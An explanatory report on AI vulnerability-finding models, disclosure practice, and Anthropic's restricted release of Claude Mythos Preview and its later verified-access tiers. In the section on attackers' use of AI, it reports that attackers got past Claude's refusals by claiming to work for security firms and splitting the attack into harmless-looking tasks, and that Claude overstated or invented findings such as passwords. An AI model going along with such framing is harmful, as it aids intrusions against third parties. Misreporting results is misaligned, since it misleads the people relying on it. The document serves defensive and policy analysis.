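# Restricting the release of AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and sharing what they find

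## Software vulnerabilities, disclosure and the choices a developer has

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow, such as handing over a private file or running a stranger's code. All large programs have them. Finding the serious ones used to take scarce specialists, but that has changed quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities, concludes that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human help.

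A model that can find a software flaw for the company that will repair it can also find that flaw for an attacker, so the model's developer has to decide who may use it. Once the model finds flaws, somebody also has to decide whom to tell and when. Developers and governments faced both decisions repeatedly in 2026. They relied on practices that the security industry had developed over decades to deal with the fact that exploiting a flaw is usually quicker than fixing it.

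### One flaw, two paths

A program that displays photographs might read a picture's size from the top of its file and set aside that much memory before copying the picture in. If the programmer forgot to check that the listed size is correct, a picture larger than its listed size will overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory, possibly including the program's record of which instruction to run next.

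An attacker who notices the missing check starts by making a picture that crashes the program. The crash is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and that the attacker can reach it. The hard part is arranging the surplus bytes so that the program runs instructions hidden in the picture. Working code or steps that do this are called an exploit. After that, the attacker only has to get people to open the picture. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maker has not heard of it, and an attack that comes before any fix exists is a zero-day attack.

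*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes a candidate report, which is a tool's suspicion of a flaw, from an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed. It separates both from an exploit chain, which combines several flaws and techniques to give an attacker control under real conditions. Most flaws never become part of a working exploit, and the market prices these categories very differently. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, but only for exclusive, working access, not for a flaw that just causes a crash. Counts of AI-found "bugs" often combine these categories.

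A researcher may instead spot the same missing check and report it to the company that makes the program or, if the program is open source, to its maintainer. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the program, and is often unpaid. Whoever receives the report has to triage it, which means checking that the flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding what to fix first. A programmer writes the patch, the change that removes the vulnerability, which here might be a single line comparing the stated size with the true one. That line needs testing, because a check that is too strict will reject valid photographs from old cameras, and one that is too loose will leave a vulnerability. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The maker then ships an update, and other companies that use the same photo code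 ship theirs, perhaps weeks later.

A patch makes nobody safer until people install it. In large organisations, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to keep the software running for everyone during the repair and then wait for users to install the patch.

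Releasing the patch also reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the program before and after the update, a technique called patch diffing. In the photo viewer, the comparison would show one new line that checks a size, and an attacker could work out from it what kind of picture the old version would mishandle. Security researchers call a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere an N-day. For most of the field's history, turning a patch into an attack was slow. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

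### Coordinated disclosure

The security industry tries to control who knows about a flaw, and when. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. The AI developer Anthropic follows a common variant, set out in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which an early patch is followed by publication about 45 days later, so that users have time to install it. The deadline's length is a compromise, because a maker who could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry, but a week would be too short to finish a fix.

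Until the flaw is published, it is under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows about it agrees to keep it secret. Embargo rules can differ widely even for the same piece of software. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Its security team will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large rollouts, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Linux distributors coordinate on a separate mailing list, where the embargo period starts with the first message, whether or not anyone has written a fix.

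Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE entry, which is a record with a standard identifier in the international list of known vulnerabilities. The identifier lets different organizations confirm that they are dealing with the same flaw. The entry does not fix the flaw, and the Linux kernel's security team leaves assigning the identifiers to another group.

For all this secrecy to protect anyone, Landolt and colleagues argue, certain things have to be true:

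- Attackers do not already know the flaw.
- The maker patches it faster than somebody else rediscovers it.
- Turning the shipped patch into an exploit takes longer than it takes most users to update.

Researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif and at OpenAI found and reported two flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, according to The Hacker News. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP itself, so a site could be open to attack even if its own code was sound. The PHP team planned to release patches on 21 October 2026 and full details a day later. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the details leaked one day before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, so someone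 outside the group handling the disclosure already knew of at least one of the flaws. Exploitation attempts became widespread soon after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions.

How much damage followed is less clear. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted on the evening of 21 October that the available reports did not establish how many attempts had succeeded. AI is also only part of the story. A small group of PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years (Ferreira, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026), so the long path had stalled well before anyone else became involved.

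### How AI weakens the conditions

The secrecy in coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that discovery is rare. This fit an older estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. But the Linux kernel's developers now instruct anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because in their experience several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". They tell reporters to keep back only the code that triggers the flaw and offer it to maintainers in private. That May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had already said that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware quoted him.

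Some experimental evidence suggests that people who use the same tool on the same program will find many of the same flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran each of several models twice on the same code. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of all the confirmed flaws were found in both runs. If the two runs found about the same number of flaws, a flaw found in one had roughly a 50% to 90% chance of being found in the other. Two strangers using different models and instructions would presumably find fewer flaws in common, so these figures don't estimate how often flaws are rediscovered in practice.

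The race between patching and rediscovery then turns on how fast people can fix things, and here AI has sped up the start of the line much more than the end. Pesoli and colleagues give a simple piece of accounting for it:

cost per real finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real)

Suppose an engineer paid $100 an hour takes an hour to check each candidate vulnerability, and one candidate in ten is real. Each real finding then costs $1,000 in checking, even if the model's work is free, and producing more candidates doesn't lower that figure. It would fall if reports came with better evidence and rise if more of them were poor. Writing, reviewing and shipping the fix cost extra. By May 2026, Anthropic had found that its progress was limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws, and no longer by finding them.

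Repair times partly support this. The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. Its median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, according to Lbath and colleagues. That is a long time to keep a flaw secret when several people may find it in the same week. Google's Chrome team was faster, with a median of 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system.

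The clearest laboratory evidence is about how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, along with the program before and after each fix. The model had no internet connection. It produced a crash for 14 of the patches and built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its open source code before it ships them, and the updated browser that fixed the flaw used in the first exploit was still 18 days away.

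Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Working from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the model still built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each in computing fees. Xiao and colleagues estimate that all eight would have been ready before Microsoft's automatic patching service had delivered the update to any device. However, the Firefox tests attacked the browser's JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

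Public records do not yet show that attacks have sped up. New CVE entries more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Yet Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited within 90 days of their CVE entry, the median delay between entry and listing is still 2 to 5 days, as it has been every year since 2022. Public exploit code has been appearing slightly later than before. The researchers suggest that either defenders have absorbed the extra load or attackers are not yet using these tools at scale or in ways the catalogues capture, but they say the records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Defenders already had little time to patch before AI was finding flaws in real software. Mandiant's average time from patch to first observed attack had dropped from 63 days in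 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023.

### What a developer can do with such a model

If disclosure no longer gives defenders enough time, controlling how the model is released might give them more. Landolt and colleagues complain that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover whether to deploy a model and give little guidance on how. Developers have tried options between full release and none before. In 2019 OpenAI, concerned about misuse, published its text generator GPT-2 in stages, with smaller versions first and the full one months later. The researcher Toby Shevlane later called a related approach "structured access": people use a model through a service that its developer controls and never receive a copy. The developer can then watch for misuse, set limits and withdraw access.

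Those ideas have grown into a range of options for releasing a dual-use model, one that is useful for both attack and defence. The most open option is full release, where everyone gets the model on the same day and on the same terms. Its most far-reaching form is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. Full release gives unpaid maintainers the same access as large companies, but it also gives that access to attackers, who need fewer steps to exploit a flaw than defenders need to fix it.

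A developer can instead release the model with safeguards. This typically means adding a safeguard classifier, a separate system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. But a defender's request may look the same as an attacker's. Lbath and colleagues examined four tasks (finding flaws, proving them, patching them and checking the patch) and regard only patching as mainly defensive. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will therefore also hinder people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

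Verified access is meant to ease that problem. The developer loosens the safeguards for users who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic does this for security professionals such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether such identity checks reduce misuse.

A still narrower option is to give access only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. The aim is to give defenders a period in which they have a more capable model than attackers do. Partners can search their own code and ship patches before the ability spreads, while everyone else has to wait for the results. Both this and verified access are forms of restricted release, in which only chosen or vetted users get the model or some of its abilities.

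Last, the developer can keep the model to itself. This gives outside attackers no help, but it helps outside defenders only if the developer looks for flaws on their behalf and reports them.

Each of the closed options works only for a limited time, and the developer does not control how long. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 four months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison on browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back.

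## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Like earlier Claude models, it is a general-purpose language model, but in testing it was far better than they were at turning software vulnerabilities into working exploits. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a group of companies and nonprofits for defensive work.

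Anthropic did not train the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Other developers are pursuing the same improvements, so they could produce models with the same ability without intending to.

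Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before. Anthropic describes this in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and risks. The public learned of the model in March through a draft announcement released by mistake, and after the magazine Fortune reported on the draft, shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

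Glasswing partners face fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would, because Anthropic's classifiers monitor their requests without blocking any. The classifiers watch for requests that almost nobody makes for a good reason, such as building a computer worm. They also watch for exploit development and, at the mildest level, searches for vulnerabilities. If Anthropic released a model this capable to everyone, it would plan to block requests to build worms and, in most cases, requests to develop exploits.

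### Who got the model

Anthropic counts itself among the twelve launch partners. The others are Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic paid for much of the use with credits and promised to report on the results within 90 days.

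The announcement gave no formal criteria for membership. Partners were to search for flaws in their "foundational systems", meaning software that many others rely on, so one flaw exposes all of them. Fixing such software can also protect people outside the project.

Anthropic was more explicit on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not name them, but sources told the trade publication CyberScoop that they included the security companies Netskope and Rubrik (*Anthropic expanding access to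 Project Glasswing*).

The June list also shows who had been missing in April. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group. All twelve launch partners were American. OpenAI was not among them, although its models were already well regarded for finding vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but independent researchers and small companies that did not maintain critical software had no obvious way to get access. In October, after six months, Anthropic merged the hand-picked group into a wider programme of verified access.

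### What the model could do

Carlini and colleagues used a simple set-up to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report, with a proof of concept if it had found a flaw. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

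Anthropic used three vulnerabilities as its public examples, all patched by the time of the announcement. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years, a mistake in how it tracked network data had let anyone crash a machine they could connect to. Finding this flaw took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

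The second example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, because ordinary videos don't come close to triggering it. The flaw was fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The model combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel so that an ordinary user of a machine could take complete control of it. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has multiple layers of defence.

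Carlini and colleagues also describe an example that, unlike these three, would let a stranger on the internet take over a machine. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system. After several hours and with no human help, it wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw.

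Anthropic also compared the two models on Firefox, using 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code sent by web pages. Mozilla had already fixed the underlying flaws. According to the system card, the model had five attempts per group, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

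Nearly all 181 successes against Firefox relied on the same two bugs, which Mythos Preview kept picking out whichever crashes it started from. When the testers removed those bugs, it still did better than the earlier models. Overall it could use four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that one unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to get past it. Success rates also depend heavily on which bugs are tested. Mythos Preview did far worse on the different browser bugs used in the later comparison with GLM-5.3.

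Anthropic designed and graded those tests itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own, starting with exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

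The institute also built a simulated company network and told the model to take it over. This takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck on the ordinary computers and never properly reached the industrial ones.

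Nobody was monitoring or defending the simulated company, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Other outside testers, whose results are in the system card, found that the model could not find a new way to break out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

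These first results probably understate the capabilities of the model the partners received. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partners received the newer version, and some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been looking at the older version's results.

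Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security tests into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, describes both models as on trend.

Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and it is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. Recorded vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose steeply after April, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview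 found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the AI tools the project had used before.

The security company XBOW got better results. Ten of its experts tested Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

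The model improved most clearly at building exploits, which was also what worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the company's main reasons for restricting the release, citing particular concern that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

### The argument for withholding it

Few people could exploit software flaws, which gave software some protection, and Mythos Preview makes that skill much less scarce. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine and had a complete, working exploit by morning. One elaborate exploit for the Linux kernel took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious, which deters a person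 much more than it hinders a model that can run in many copies at once.

When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale that day, attackers could have used it to find many of the same flaws long before anyone fixed them.

Anthropic judged that it did not have good enough filters to release the model to the public, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. As late as June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

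Withholding the model could only briefly delay wider access to its ability to find vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. The argument for withholding Claude Mythos Preview therefore depends on defenders making good use of the head start.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers do now. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. When they first appeared, people worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did, but today fuzzers mainly help defenders. The researchers warn that attackers could gain more from AI at first if developers are careless about releases.

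The comparison with fuzzers is a forecast, and it could be wrong. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possible futures in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If models are now one step beyond human ability, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws that defenders can work through. But every new model might instead reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, in which case a head start would help with today's flaws, but defenders would face the same problem at the next release. Stamos still called Glasswing "really necessary" because he expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

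### What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's publicly available coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes after only a few minutes of review.

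The case supports Anthropic's doubts about filters. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The sustained activity eventually caught Anthropic's attention, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

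The operation is less informative about the danger of new exploits, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Claude ran these tools faster and on more targets than people could have. But it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. At the time, Anthropic argued that such cases were no reason to stop releasing models, since defenders needed the same abilities. Five months later, with Mythos Preview, it still wanted defenders to have those abilities but no longer wanted to sell them to everyone.

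In May 2026 Google reported a case much closer to what Anthropic had feared. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in its own set-up probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

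Google's researchers thought it unlikely that the group had used Mythos Preview, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. The case supports Anthropic's argument that the threat was real, since criminals were using AI to build zero-day exploits. But it weakens the argument for withholding the model, because the criminals could apparently build them without it, which limits how much any one developer can prevent by holding back its best model.

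Anthropic's own records suggest that the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers is narrowing. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to carry out an attack, rather than for their technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a workshop for producing exploits run by Chinese undergraduates.

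These reports are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Anthropic, quoted by WDBO, said that it had picked the most notable and novel cases, which were not typical misuse. A company also sees only the misuse it catches on its own service. Lbath and colleagues reviewed public records and did not find that attackers were exploiting newly listed flaws faster than before. The reports do show that states and criminals will use whatever models they can get, but not how much more damage those attackers would have done with Mythos Preview.

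### A decision outside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is a voluntary framework that sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them.

This is because Anthropic, in the system card, applies the policy to chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risk from these remained low. Anthropic discusses hacking ability in a separate chapter, where it writes that it has "elected to restrict access".

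Because the policy did not require the restriction, it also did not specify when the restriction should end or what a similar model would have to do to be restricted too. Anthropic could have changed its mind at any time without breaking a commitment. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a formal category for cyber ability. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" in that category, the first of its models to get that rating, but released it anyway. A formal category therefore does not necessarily lead to a stricter outcome.

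The policy did require that if Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it publish a discussion of how the new model changed the assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, argues that the company failed to do this in time. Whether it did depends partly on what counts as a release. Anthropic published its discussion with the announcement on 7 April, but by its own account, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

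### Was it publicity?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", although as a direct competitor he had reasons to play it down. Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no such stake, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He found it odd that the company reported a great many vulnerabilities but very few patches, and he objected that it withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

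Carlini and colleagues had conceded part of this in April, when they wrote that their secrecy made some claims "difficult to verify". Publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so they published hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from documents. Nobody can work out a document from its hash or later produce a different document that matches it. Once a flaw is patched and Anthropic releases the report on it, anyone can confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Until then a hash proves very little because, as the researchers note, the files could be empty.

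Outsiders could check a few things sooner. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI, looked up the OpenBSD flaw. He found the patch, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The UK institute and XBOW, also outside Anthropic, could run their tests only because Anthropic had given them access. Everyone else had to wait. Restricting a model has the awkward side effect of preventing most people from testing the claims used to justify the restriction.

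Besides asking for evidence, Schneier wrote that Mythos was simply not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he was complaining was missing. The curl result and AISLE's claim give Schneier some support, but XBOW's test is evidence against him. Neither the curl result nor AISLE's claim addresses Mythos's improvement in building exploits, which has much stronger evidence behind it and mattered more to the decision to withhold the model.

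Willison accepted that talk of a dangerous model builds buzz, but he thought the caution was justified in this case and called some extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He relied partly on people who had nothing to gain from Anthropic's publicity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, had noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, was spending hours a day on such reports, many of them very good. The reports made it plausible that a stronger model would cause serious trouble, although they came from models that were already available and so were not evidence about Mythos Preview itself.

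Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but the model could still be dangerous. The tests are better evidence than the publicity of whether it could do what the company reported.

### An advantage for the chosen firms

Restricting access also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. Of the seven security firms whose shares fell in March, only CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners. The others included Zscaler, SentinelOne and Netskope, which sell to many of the same customers. CyberScoop's sources said Netskope joined in June, which would be about two months after CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

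Anthropic has a partial answer. When Apple or Microsoft patches a flaw, all its customers can install the fix, and partners were also searching open-source code that everyone uses. Those without access could do a lot with models already on sale. Using Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they advised companies to start with public models instead of waiting. These points address the security of people outside the group but not the commercial advantage of being inside it, and Anthropic alone decided who got in.

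Some critics were more worried about Anthropic itself. The journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now had powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Researchers who report flaws always know about them before the public does, but usually only a few at a time, while Anthropic knew about thousands, most of them unpatched. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that this concentrates power and risk, since thieves now had much more reason to steal the model.

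Anthropic said it had briefed US officials on what the model could do. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over this kind of work. No such body existed in April, and no outsider had a say in whom Anthropic chose to give access to the model.

### The leak

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They had reportedly used it regularly in the two weeks since. Bloomberg's sources were documents and one person who asked not to be named.

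One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's usual practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a startup involved in AI training. They then guessed where the model was, without needing any sophisticated hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as reported in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

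The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so the leak did no known harm. The users reached the model through a service that Anthropic controls, so the company could still cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had stolen the model files. But they were apparently still using it when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic monitors for dangerous requests, and people who avoid security work may never trigger that monitoring. A cautious spy could have avoided detection the same way for a while.

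David Lindner, the security chief at the firm Contrast Security, thought that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and thought each new partner made a leak more likely. He also concluded that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess that no public evidence supports. His point about numbers is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic roughly quadrupled the membership in June because defenders outside the first group needed the model too. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need similar tools. It could not reach that many by choosing partners one by one, and with so many users it could no longer count on keeping attackers out.

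## Verified access: who may use the cyber abilities of Claude and GPT models

With verified access, a developer does not have to pick users by hand. OpenAI began offering it in February 2026, and Anthropic moved to it in stages between June and October. By December both companies had access tiers, an application process and published rules.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers sent cyber requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic lifted those safeguards for the partners using Mythos 5.

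Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it still lacked safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. With Fable 5, it got around this largely by giving up precision. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "blocking dual-use cyber work", which includes much of what defenders do. A filter that doesn't have to distinguish defenders from attackers is presumably much easier to build.

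US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend both models in June, but the company kept the arrangement afterwards. It next released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in November by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The 5.2 versions are again "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The names soon stopped showing which model was best at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, ahead of Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. Yet Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Anyone who found a reliable way past the Opus classifiers would have had a stronger hacking tool than the restricted model. Mythos 5.2 beats both, at 76.3%, but the public can buy that model too, as Fable 5.2. An attacker who wanted Anthropic's best model in April had to find a way to get access to it,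 but can now buy it and has to get past the classifiers instead.

### Results without the model

In August Anthropic added a way to benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. Anthropic reasoned that the risk is highest when a person can write prompts and try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less damage.

Since 21 August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code, have been able to use Mythos 5 to run their scans. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they cannot give Mythos their own instructions. They repair flaws with whichever models their organisation already has, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools on similar terms. Such a tool might suggest patches but offer no way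 to ask for an exploit.

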